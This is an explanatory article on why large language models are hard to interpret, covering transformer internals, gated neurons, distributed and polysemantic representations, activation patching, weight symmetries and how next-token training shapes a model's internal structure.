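# Why Large Language Models Are Hard to Interpret: Distributed Representations, Polysemantic Neurons and Next-Token Training

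## The parts of a transformer and the ways concepts can be stored in them

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until those probabilities fit a very large collection of text. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure, but nobody chooses what a given weight or unit will represent, and the finished model's parts are unlabeled. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out from those parts how a model arrives at its output.

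Language models have proved difficult to interpret because what a model has learned about one thing tends to spread over many units, and a single unit often responds to things with no obvious connection. Recent papers disagree about whether single units are really so hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the problem as a reason to look for other units of analysis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues from experiments on a current model that individual units can be interpreted, at least when they respond strongly. Understanding this disagreement requires knowing the main parts of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

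### From a token to a prediction

A good model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". It first splits the prompt into tokens. Models differ in how they do this, and *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that one version of Meta's Llama needs four tokens for "Colosseum" alone. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer adds to the stream twice, first through its attention heads and then through its multilayer perceptron (MLP).

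*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this way of describing a transformer standard. In this account, the residual stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that heads and MLP layers have added so far. The stream does no processing of its own, so whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component cancels it. Researchers therefore say that components "read from" and "write to" the stream.

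The last token, "in", starts with a vector that carries no information about the Colosseum, so the attention heads have to supply it. Each head computes a query vector at the current position and compares it with key vectors at that position and earlier ones only. Positions that match better get larger weights, and the weights sum to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the contents of those positions, passes the result through a fixed matrix and adds it to the stream at "in". A head that puts most of its weight on the last piece of "Colosseum" therefore copies part of what the stream holds there to the end of the prompt. Separate matrices determine where a head reads and what it copies. All the heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up.

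The MLP layer then processes each position separately. At "in", it receives a rescaled copy of the stream, which now includes the information the attention heads moved there, and passes it through thousands of neurons. The layer adds the neurons' summed output back to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The model makes a prediction at every position in the prompt. To produce more than one token, it appends the chosen token to the text and runs again.

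Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from one common rescaling before the final step. A researcher can therefore split the score of "Rome" into the amounts that each head, MLP layer and even neuron contributed. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe this method, called direct logit attribution, in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. It measures only direct effects, so it may attribute almost none of the score to the head that copied "Colosseum" to the last position, even though later neurons could not have raised the score without that head.

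### What one neuron adds

An MLP layer with n neurons computes the following sum, where x is the vector it receives:

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Each w is one neuron's output vector, which is fixed after training. Each a is that neuron's activation, a single number that depends on x. A neuron can therefore move the residual stream only along one line, and the input determines how far and, in most current models, in which direction.

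In the original transformer the activation could not fall below zero, so a neuron either added its output vector or did nothing. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed gated versions, which performed better. One of these, SwiGLU, has since become a standard part of open models: *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among its users. A SwiGLU neuron has two vectors on its input side, a gate vector g and a linear input vector u, and its activation is

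a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The dot product g·x measures how far x points along g, and u·x does the same for u. SiLU(z) equals z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is almost exactly z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. In between, it dips to a minimum of about −0.28.

If g·x is 4, the first factor is 3.9. The activation is then about 11.8 when u·x is 3 and about −11.8 when u·x is −3. The gate is open in both cases, so the sign of u·x determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector. If g·x is −6 instead, the size of the activation is only about 0.04 for either value of u·x. When g·x is mildly negative, the activation is small and has the opposite sign to u·x. For example, if g·x is −1 and u·x is 3, the activation is about −0.8.

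Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, illustrate the two signs with a neuron whose gate detects that a verb should come next and whose linear input detects the word "review". When a verb should come next, the neuron strengthens "review" if the stream already points toward it. If the stream points away from "review", the activation turns negative and the neuron weakens the word further. These two signs are the neuron's poles, and a researcher who collects only the texts with the highest activations will see only one of them. Which pole counts as positive is arbitrary, since flipping the signs of both u and the output vector doesn't change the neuron's behavior.

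Researchers have a mathematical reason to examine neurons rather than the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate the whole space of the stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with identical behavior. There is therefore no special reason to expect the stream's 300th coordinate, for example, to mean anything. Inside an MLP layer, a rotation that mixed neurons together would change the output, because the gating acts on each neuron separately. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that neurons are more likely than arbitrary axes to have a meaning of their own, though any particular neuron may not.

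Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, 14,336 neurons per MLP layer and 32 attention heads per layer, according to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and a configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. In total, it has 458,752 neurons and 1,024 heads. Each neuron has three vectors of 4,096 numbers (gate, linear input and output), so the neurons hold about 5.6 billion of the model's roughly 8 billion weights. The largest Llama 3 model has about 6.7 million neurons. Some newer models, including the one that Tigges and colleagues studied, divide each MLP layer into "experts" and run only a few of them for each token, but the neurons inside the experts still have the gated form.

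The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than a transformer has neurons. Halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, about 229,000 neurons have already written to a vector of 4,096 numbers, or 56 neurons per dimension, and another 229,000 in later layers have yet to read from it. Elhage and colleagues made a similar calculation for a 50-layer model and expected a stream shared by so many neurons to be unusually hard to interpret.

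### Local and distributed codes

How might a network store concepts in its units? The simplest arrangement is a local code, with one unit for each concept. In a distributed code, each concept involves several units and each unit takes part in several concepts. Four units are enough to show the difference:

| Concept | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Paris | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
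| comma | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 1 |
| blue | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 0 |
| seven | no unit left | 0 1 0 1 |
| French | no unit left | 0 0 1 1 |

The local code is easy to read but full after four concepts. The distributed code fits six, and it also tolerates damage. If the first unit fails, the local code loses "dog" altogether, while the six patterns of the distributed code all remain different from one another. The price shows when two concepts occur together. "Dog" with "French" turns on all four units, and so does "Paris" with "seven", and so does "comma" with "blue", so nothing that reads these units could tell the three pairs apart. (Superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, relies on directions that overlap much less than these.)

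The idea of distributed representations is much older than language models. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart argued for them in 1986 as part of connectionism, which sought to explain thought through networks of simple units. Two years later, Paul Smolensky argued that in such networks patterns across many units carry meaning, and that a single unit need not stand for anything a person could name.

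Neuroscientists had been arguing over a similar choice since around 1969, when Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT a story about a surgeon who removes every brain cell that responds to a patient's mother. The term "grandmother cell" came to mean a neuron that fires for only one person or object. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded cells in epilepsy patients that came close to this, including one that fired for pictures of the actress Halle Berry and for her written name. But they could show each patient only about a hundred pictures, so they could not establish that a cell would stay silent for everything else. Anyone who inspects a language model's neuron on a limited sample of text has the same problem.

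The first unit in the table is polysemantic because it responds to several concepts that seem unrelated, namely dogs, Paris and commas. A monosemantic unit responds to only one concept. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, that changing the neuron's activation must also affect the model's behavior for each concept. A neuron that fires on unrelated texts without affecting behavior would not qualify. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic also depends on how concepts are defined. A neuron that fires on "Rome", "Paris" and "Madrid" has three meanings if each city is a concept, but only one if the concept is "European capital". Tigges and colleagues raise this point against the label itself and prefer to classify neurons by what they do in the network.

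A distributed code does not have to be polysemantic. For example, the four units could stand for "animal", "lives in the house", "has wheels" and "larger than a person". A dog turns on the first two, a horse the first and last, and a truck the last two. Each unit has one clear meaning, even though none represents dogs specifically. Hinton found something like this in 1986 in a small network he trained on family relationships. Some of its units came to represent a person's generation or nationality, although nobody had programmed it to use those properties.

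When no single neuron represents a concept, researchers look for a direction, which is a vector in the space of activations. The pattern 1 1 0 0 for "dog" is a direction in a space with four axes. The dot product of that pattern with the current activations measures how strongly the direction is present. It is 2 for "dog", 1 for "Paris" and 0 for "French". A single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis. Much current work assumes that models store features, the properties they represent and use, as directions. Barez and colleagues describe this assumption as a hypothesis without rigorous proof, and they cite cases in which a concept appears to occupy a low-dimensional manifold, such as a curve or surface, rather than a line.

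### Testing what a part does

Watching a neuron fire shows only a correlation, so researchers intervene on the neuron to find out whether the model uses it. In ablation, they switch off a component, or hold it at a fixed value, and measure how the model's output changes. For example, researchers might set a neuron's activation to zero and check whether the probability of "Rome" drops.

Zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement value, because a neuron whose activation is usually near 2 is not meaningfully "off" at 0. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the component's average value over a dataset slightly more principled. An ablation may also put later layers into a state that never arises on real text, in which case the damage is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

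Ablation also doesn't show which kind of information a component carries. "The Colosseum is in" is an English phrase, names a particular landmark, and calls for a location, and removing a component that matters for any of these can spoil the answer. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on a similar prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and saves the internal values. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one of its internal values with the corresponding saved one. If the prediction moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that value carried information about the landmark. The difference can't come from the language, the grammar or the request for a location, because these are the same in both prompts. To test for information about the language instead, the researcher could use an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

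Lincroft and colleagues took the residual stream vector at "Tower", at layer 20 of a run on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and placed it in a run about the Colosseum. The prediction changed from Rome to Paris. This locates the information at one layer and one token position, but the vector contains the output of every earlier component at that position, so finding the heads or neurons responsible requires patching smaller parts of the model.

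Patching a value from a working run into a failing one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the two tests can disagree. If an answer needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone achieves nothing, while corrupting A alone breaks the answer. If either component is enough, restoring A repairs the answer, but corrupting A does no visible harm because B still works. A researcher who ran only the corrupting test would then wrongly conclude that neither component mattered.

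Patching one component at a time has a more general limitation, which *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) measures in an idealised setting. In the space of cubic functions of two internal values, with simple linear connections, single patches cannot detect 30% of the dimensions. With five values, the share rises to 71.4%. These figures match the proportion of terms in a cubic polynomial that multiply different variables together, which is 3 of 10 for two variables and 40 of 56 for five. They are not error rates for real models, but they suggest that the limitation grows quickly as more components share a task.

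### Three questions that people often merge

Whether a neuron has one meaning, whether a concept has one location, and whether training favors either arrangement are separate questions, though writers on interpretability often treat an answer to one as an answer to the others. Four units are enough to show that the first two can have different answers. In the local code, every unit has one meaning and every concept has one location, while in the distributed code of the table, neither is true. In the code with "animal" and "has wheels", each unit has one meaning, but concepts are spread across several units. The reverse is also possible. If the first unit responds to both "dog" and "comma" and no other unit responds to either, each of those concepts has one location, but the unit has two meanings.

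To learn whether a neuron has one meaning, researchers collect the inputs that activate it and check what its output does. Tigges and colleagues divide this into three tests: whether the neuron plays an identifiable role, whether a short description covers the range of inputs it responds to strongly, and whether any description is precise enough to predict when it fires. A neuron could pass one of these tests and fail another.

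To learn whether a concept has one location, researchers start from the concept and test many components. Finding one location doesn't show that it is the only one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction in the residual stream that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. This direction clearly matters, but the model may also represent refusal in other places that nobody has looked for yet.

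Answering the question about training requires comparing models or analyzing what the training objective rewards. That objective, the cross-entropy loss, depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the tokens that actually came next, so two networks with the same predictions get the same loss even if their internals are entirely different. Training may still be more likely to produce one than the other, because the gating inside MLP layers already distinguishes neurons from other directions, and the method used to adjust the weights may also favor some internal structures.

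## What next-token training rewards and what it leaves open

In the main stage of training, a model reads text that already exists, so the training procedure always knows which token came next. It scores the model's predictions with the cross-entropy loss. For a text with N tokens to predict, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, tᵢ, after reading the ones before it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.9 after "The Colosseum is in", that position adds 0.105 nats to the sum. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.693, and at 0.01 it adds 4.605.

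Weights and activations enter this formula only through p. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, use a standard identity to split the average loss into two parts:

average loss = H(r) + KL(r ‖ p)

Here r is the distribution of the training text. Its entropy, H(r), measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from r, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's distribution matches r, whatever the model's internal arrangement. Guarantees based on this loss alone also concern only the model's output. For example, *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves for recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, that minimizing next-token loss leads to models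 whose longer continuations a computationally limited observer can't tell from the training text.

Many current models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) investigates which of a model's features this stage strengthens or suppresses. The features may well change, but the reward doesn't measure them. A grader scores the model's text, or a program checks whether its code runs, so two networks with the same output probabilities earn the same reward on average, unless the reward is computed from their activations.

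Weight decay, a common part of training, does depend on the network's internals, because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights. But a network with small weights isn't necessarily easy to interpret.

### Changes that leave every prediction intact

Anyone with a model's weights can change its internals without changing its predictions, most simply by reordering neurons. If two neurons in an MLP layer swap positions, along with the three weight vectors belonging to each, the layer adds up the same terms in a different order. The number of possible orders for the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has more than 53,000 digits. Reordering doesn't make the model any harder to read, but because the order is arbitrary, there is no reason to expect neuron 300 in one training run to resemble neuron 300 in another.

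Doubling a gated neuron's linear input vector u and halving its output vector changes an activation of 11.8 to 23.6, but the neuron still adds exactly the same amount to the residual stream. (The gate vector has to stay the same because SiLU doesn't scale proportionally. SiLU(1) is 0.73 and SiLU(2) is 1.76, which is more than twice as much.) An activation of 10 is therefore neither large nor small in itself, and comparing raw activations across neurons can mislead. Weight decay limits this freedom by penalizing the vectors' squared lengths. If both vectors start with length 1, the sum of their squared lengths rises from 2 to 4.25 after the change, so the penalty is lower when the lengths are balanced.

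Attention heads can be rescaled in a similar way, by scaling a head's queries up and its keys down. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows that this can make a common measure of a head's importance unreliable. The measure is the gradient, or how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the head's weights. Kim rescaled the heads of a text classifier, checked that its predictions stayed the same, and then used gradients to choose 22 heads to remove from each version. The two lists differed in four heads. After the removal, one version classified 94.84% of the test sentences correctly and the other 50.92%, about as good as guessing. Kim also proves that, as long as the gradients aren't zero, suitable rescalings can put independently scalable heads in any order. A gradient ranking therefore depends partly on how the network's weights are scaled, even when its predictions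 are the same.

A rotation of the residual stream is a much larger change, and two coordinates are enough to show how it works. Suppose the first coordinate measures how strongly the text concerns Italy and the second how strongly it calls for a place name. One neuron reads the first coordinate and writes to the second, and its activation equals its input whenever that is positive. The rotation sends every vector (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y):

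| Quantity | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the neuron | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Neuron's input vector | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Neuron's activation | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron's output vector | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Stream after the neuron | (2, 3) | (−1.2, 3.4) |
| Final vector for "Rome" | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) |
| Logit of "Rome" | 5 | 5 |

In the rotated network, the coordinates no longer represent Italy individually. The first changes from 0.4 to −1.2 when the neuron acts, although the text is still just as much about Italy. But the neuron's activation and the score for "Rome" are the same as in the original network.

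In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove that this works for a full transformer. The rotation doesn't affect the nonlinear step inside each layer because the layer's input matrix cancels the rotation before that step and its output matrix reapplies it afterwards (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026).

The remaining obstacle is normalization, which rescales the stream before each layer. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by a quantity proportional to its length, which rotation doesn't change. In the table, (2, 3) and (−1.2, 3.4) both have a squared length of 13. But most models also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, and gains learned for the old coordinates would be wrong for the new ones. Multiplying the gains into the next layer's input matrices before rotating solves this. An older method, LayerNorm,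 also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which removes the vector's component along the fixed direction (1, 1, …, 1). Ashkboos and colleagues move that step into the neighboring matrices too.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a random rotation to a model with 200 million parameters. The model's loss was about 3.02 nats, and the rotation changed it by less than the difference between training runs that start from different random weights. Rounding caused these tiny changes.

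Within an attention head, the freedom extends beyond rotations to any invertible linear change. A head in Llama-3.1-8B compresses what it copies into 128 numbers with one matrix, the value matrix, and expands them again with another, the output matrix. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that only the product of the two matters, so inserting any invertible 128-by-128 matrix after the first and its inverse before the second leaves the output unchanged. The survey finds the same freedom between queries and keys, because a head uses them only through their dot products. In models where several heads share one set of keys and values, the same change must apply to all of those heads.

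Most current open models restrict the query-key case by using rotary position encoding. It rotates each pair of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the dot product reflects how far apart two tokens are. Any change to queries and keys must be compatible with all these rotations. Bento and Seabra (2026) work out in *GaugeQuant* that the only rotations still allowed are separate ones within each pair. A 128-dimensional head therefore has 64 free angles, instead of the 8,128 of an unrestricted rotation. Kim notes that a whole head can also still be scaled. The copying side of the head doesn't involve positions, so it keeps all its freedom.

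### Why neurons keep their own axes

None of these changes can mix neurons with one another. To explain why, Ferrando and colleagues first imagine an MLP layer without its nonlinearity. The layer would then be two consecutive matrices, and one could insert a rotation and its inverse between them without changing the output, just as with the value and output matrices of a head. The neurons' axes would be as arbitrary as the coordinates of the residual stream.

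With the nonlinearity back in place, a later matrix can't simply undo the rotation, because rotating before the nonlinearity gives a different result from rotating after it. For example, two neurons of the older kind, which set negative values to zero, turn inputs of (2, −1) into activations of (2, 0). Applying the table's rotation to the inputs first gives (2, 1), which the neurons leave unchanged because neither value is negative. Rotating the original activations instead gives (1.2, 1.6). In gated neurons, the multiplication of the gate by the linear input is a second obstacle, as Bento and Seabra point out. They wanted to rotate MLP activations because this makes a model easier to store at low precision, but they had to leave the rotation in the running model as an extra operation, which added 3.2% to 5.1% to the MLP block's computing time.

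Interpretability researchers call neurons a privileged basis because the architecture treats their axes differently from all others. The nonlinearity makes it hard to replace a trained layer's neurons with mixtures of them without changing the layer's output. This is true whether each neuron had one meaning or several, so the neurons in a privileged basis don't necessarily have clear individual meanings.

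The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also cause a model to use some axes differently from others. In principle the coordinates of the residual stream should be arbitrary, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of their model had extreme values. If the directions of the features were random, large features would be spread thinly over all the coordinates. They then trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned just as well without extreme values in the stream, so the extreme values weren't needed for learning. After ruling out normalization and rounding, they suspected Adam, a widely used optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, but they didn't consider the question settled. When other researchers later ran Adam with its gradients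 stored in a rotated basis, the extreme values disappeared.

A small calculation shows how Adam can do this. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (2, 1). Ordinary gradient descent steps in proportion to the gradient. Adam divides each coordinate by its own recent size, so its first step is equally large in both, along (1, 1). In a copy of the network rotated as in the table, the gradient is (0.4, 2.2), and Adam again steps along (1, 1). In the original coordinates, that second step points along (1.4, −0.2). The two networks therefore begin to diverge, although they computed the same function and had the same loss before the step.

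*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) reports this effect in transformers. Singh started pairs of models that were identical except for a rotation inside each head. Under gradient descent, they remained equivalent apart from rounding. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices, which determine which tokens a head attends to, differed by 56%. The choice of optimizer influences which of many possible solutions a model reaches. Singh's experiments don't show whether Adam's solutions are easier or harder for people to interpret.

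### When the loss favors mixing

So far the loss has been indifferent to readability. It can also favor a polysemantic neuron over a monosemantic one, as Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, show with a very small example from their work at Anthropic. Four contexts, A, B, C and D, are equally likely, and a different token follows each. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and it predicts the next token from that alone. The best it can do is to spread its probability evenly over the tokens that are still possible:

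| Contexts that turn the neuron on | Loss when on | Loss when off | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | ln 4 | 1.386 |
| A | 0 | ln 3 | 0.75 × ln 3 = 0.824 |
| A and B | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 = 0.693 |
| A, B and C | ln 3 | 0 | 0.824 |

A neuron that responds only to A lets the model predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and leaves three candidates otherwise. One that responds to both A and B always leaves two candidates, which gives a lower loss because an on/off signal conveys the most information when it is on half the time. The difference is much larger with 100 equally likely contexts instead of four. A neuron that responds to only one of them lowers the loss by 0.056 nats, while one that responds to 50 lowers it by 0.693.

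The example shows that reserving a neuron for one rare thing may be a poor use of it. It does not show that combining unrelated meanings gives a lower loss than combining related ones. Pairing A with B, C or D gives the same result, so a neuron for "Rome" and "Paris" would do as well as one for "Rome" and a comma. Related groupings can even give a lower loss if their contexts have something in common. For example, if the same token follows both A and B, a neuron that responds to these two reaches a loss of 0.347, while one that responds to A and C stays at 0.693.

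The pressure to mix contexts in this example also depends on neurons being scarce. With two neurons, the model can predict perfectly if A turns on neither, B the first, C the second and D both, so that each neuron responds to two contexts. If the first neuron responded only to A and the second only to B, the model couldn't tell C from D, and its loss would be 0.347. With three neurons, the model can give one each to A, B and C and represent D by leaving all three off. This also allows perfect prediction, so mixing no longer lowers the loss. The example doesn't show how strong the pressure is in a real model, which depends on how many useful distinctions there are for each available neuron.

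The result also depends on the loss function. Bricken and colleagues note that a model trained on squared error may do equally well with either kind of neuron. In the four-context example, the squared error, summed over the four tokens, averages exactly 0.5 whether the neuron responds to one context or two. Cross-entropy is lower when it responds to two.

Bricken and colleagues had hoped to build language models with readable neurons by keeping most neurons inactive. In the extreme case, they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, which needs several neurons to be active together. The neurons were still polysemantic, so superposition could not be the only cause. The team explained this result with the four-context example and concluded that models trained on cross-entropy will generally represent more features ambiguously rather than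 fewer features cleanly.

The experiment is good evidence that polysemantic neurons don't require superposition. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, partly because Bricken and colleagues describe it in only a few sentences and don't say how many neurons were affected. The model in the experiment can also activate only one neuron at a time, so it can't represent a French question with one neuron for "French" and another for "question". It needs a separate neuron for each combination and soon runs out, whereas an ordinary MLP layer can activate many neurons at once.

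### What accurate prediction forces a model to represent

The freedom described so far might suggest that training determines nothing about a model's internals, but this would go too far. At the last layer, the link between representation and prediction is simple enough to work out. Let f(x) be the final vector for a context x, and let v be the vector by which the last matrix scores a given token. Comparing any token y with a fixed reference token y₀ gives

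ln [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (v_y − v_y₀)

The left side contains only output probabilities. If f(x) has 4,096 dimensions, then 4,096 such equations are enough to solve for it, as long as the vectors in brackets point in sufficiently different directions. A second model of the same size that makes identical predictions has the same left sides, so its final vectors must equal the first model's multiplied by some fixed matrix. Researchers call this linear identifiability. It means that linear readouts can extract the same information from either model's final vectors.

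Real models never make identical predictions, though, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives an example of two models with a small KL divergence and very different representations. This can happen with rare tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the logarithms differ by 6.9. That is a large change on the left side of the equation, but the token adds only about 0.000007 nats to the divergence. Two models can therefore have almost the same loss but quite different final vectors.

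Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to say what the final vectors contain. They assume that hidden concepts, each with a limited number of possible values, generate both the context and the next token. If the concepts were language (English or French) and tense (past or present), there would be four combinations, c₁ to c₄. Under their conditions,

f(x) ≈ A · [ln p(c₁ | x), ln p(c₂ | x), …] + b

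where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. In words, the final vector is approximately a linear function of the log probabilities that an ideal reader would give to each combination of concepts after reading the context. This would explain why changing a single concept, for instance from "man" to "woman" or from "king" to "queen", tends to shift the vector in about the same direction, and why simple linear classifiers can detect concepts.

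The theorem needs several assumptions. Training must have made the model's probabilities equal to the true ones. The scoring vectors must be diverse enough, as in the argument above. The text must almost determine the concepts behind it. Switching between the tokens used in the proof must change the probabilities of the concepts only slightly, whether or not the context is known. Liu and colleagues consider this natural because each concept can produce many tokens, but a token like "Rome" reveals a lot about the topic. Finally, the context must influence the next token only through the concepts, so if a text is likely to repeat an unusual spelling, the spelling has to count as a concept too. Liu and colleagues call the hidden variables human-interpretable, but the proof would work just as well for variables that no person could name.

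Liu and colleagues' tests on real models support parts of this picture. For each of 27 two-valued concepts, they computed the direction in which the final vector changes and trained a linear classifier. Across Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, each classifier aligned with its own concept's direction much more than with the others. The match within each concept isn't surprising, because the classifiers learned from the same sentence pairs that defined the directions, so the separation between concepts is more informative. Neither result tests the logarithmic formula directly.

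Even if the theorem holds exactly, it covers only the last layer and doesn't give each concept its own place in the representation. Thirty binary concepts have more than a billion combinations, which A must map into a few thousand dimensions. The theorem also doesn't describe neurons, since f(x) is the normalized residual stream at the end of the model.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the argument to earlier layers. They distinguish two claims that are easy to confuse. Statistical identifiability means that separate training runs arrive at the same representation, while structural identifiability means that this representation matches the factors that really produced the data. Their main theorem concerns the first claim. If two models have reached the best possible loss, and that loss fixes their outputs,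 then their representations at an intermediate layer agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

ε = c × √(2L + L²) × Δ

Here c and Δ don't depend on the model, and L measures how much the later layers stretch or compress small distances. When L = 0, the error is zero. If the later layers distort distances by up to 1%, the square root is 0.14, and if they distort them by up to 10%, it is 0.46. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to test. It would fail, for example, if some direction of the residual stream had no effect on the later layers.

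The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the kind of change that hid "Italy" in the two-dimensional example. Nelson and colleagues remove this ambiguity with independent component analysis, a method for finding the axes along which the data vary independently. If the underlying components really are independent, it recovers the same axes from each model, up to order and sign. But researchers apply this method after training, so it doesn't imply that the model's own neurons line up with those axes.

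Wang (2026) proves in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* that accurate prediction places the vectors of two tokens close together when the tokens occur in similar contexts, as "Monday" and "Tuesday" do. In a simulation with 16 groups of related tokens, the distances between groups had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts, although the model never received the group labels. The guarantee is weaker for rare tokens because its error term is the square root of the ratio of prediction error to token frequency. With a prediction error of 0.0001, the term is 0.1 for a token that makes up 1% of the text. For a token that makes up 0.01%, it is 1, which is too large for the bound to be informative. Wang also notes that prediction alone narrows the representation to a class of equivalent ones, but does not determine which coordinates the model uses.

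### Readability as a by-product

Next-token training doesn't reward readable parts, so a low loss can't guarantee them. This is a common explanation for why language models are hard to interpret, but it is incomplete. Training doesn't reward unreadable parts either, apart from special cases like the single neuron with four contexts, so the lack of a reward for readability is no reason to expect unreadable parts rather than readable ones.

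Next-token loss rewards matching the training text whether or not the text is true, but models often answer correctly because much of what people write is correct. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues studied whether sixteen open models moved toward the right answer as they became more certain while reasoning. This link was unreliable in models with only next-token pretraining, and generally became more reliable after further training on worked solutions or with rewards. A property that the loss doesn't directly reward can therefore come from the data or from another part of training. Unlike correct answers, readable neurons have no examples in the training text, so any pressure toward them has to come from the architecture, the optimizer or the structure of the prediction task.

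The path a network takes through training can affect its internal structure, and this is clearest in networks much simpler than language models. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position as input and returns its color, so what any neuron does can be displayed as an image. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the software bred variations of them. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture. The bred network had orderly parts, and changing its weights tended to vary recognizable aspects of the skull. In the trained network, single concepts were split over disconnected pieces, and aspects that should have been independent changed together.

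These two networks compute the same picture in different ways, and neither is a rotated or reordered version of the other. A loss based only on the picture would be the same for both. The comparison doesn't show that language models are equally disorganized, since each network only had to learn a single image and the bred one had a very unusual history. Kumar and colleagues present the extension to large models as a hypothesis and don't claim that gradient descent always has this effect.

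The symmetries give some reason for optimism about interpreting neurons. Of the changes described above, those that affect MLP neurons just reorder or rescale them, which doesn't turn a neuron with one meaning into a neuron with several. Whether a trained model's neurons are readable therefore depends on what the model learned, whereas the coordinates of its residual stream depend partly on an arbitrary choice. Developers could try to reward readability directly, for example by penalizing the number of active neurons, but the models with one active neuron show that sparse activity alone may not be enough.

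## What makes a neuron activate: the evidence that neurons are polysemantic

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of text and look for something in common among the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. They write a short description of the pattern and then test whether it predicts the neuron's activations on new text. Between 2021 and 2023, studies that used this procedure or a similar one convinced much of the field that most neurons are polysemantic. The procedure has several flaws, some of which make neurons look simpler than they are and others less coherent.

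### From top examples to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the procedure with GPT-4 and applied it to GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and used the 20 that activated each neuron most, according to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-4 read some of the top excerpts along with the neuron's activations and wrote a description of the neuron. A second instance of GPT-4, given only this description and some other text, predicted the neuron's activation at each token. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 wrote each description from five 64-token excerpts and predicted activations on a scale from 0 to 10.

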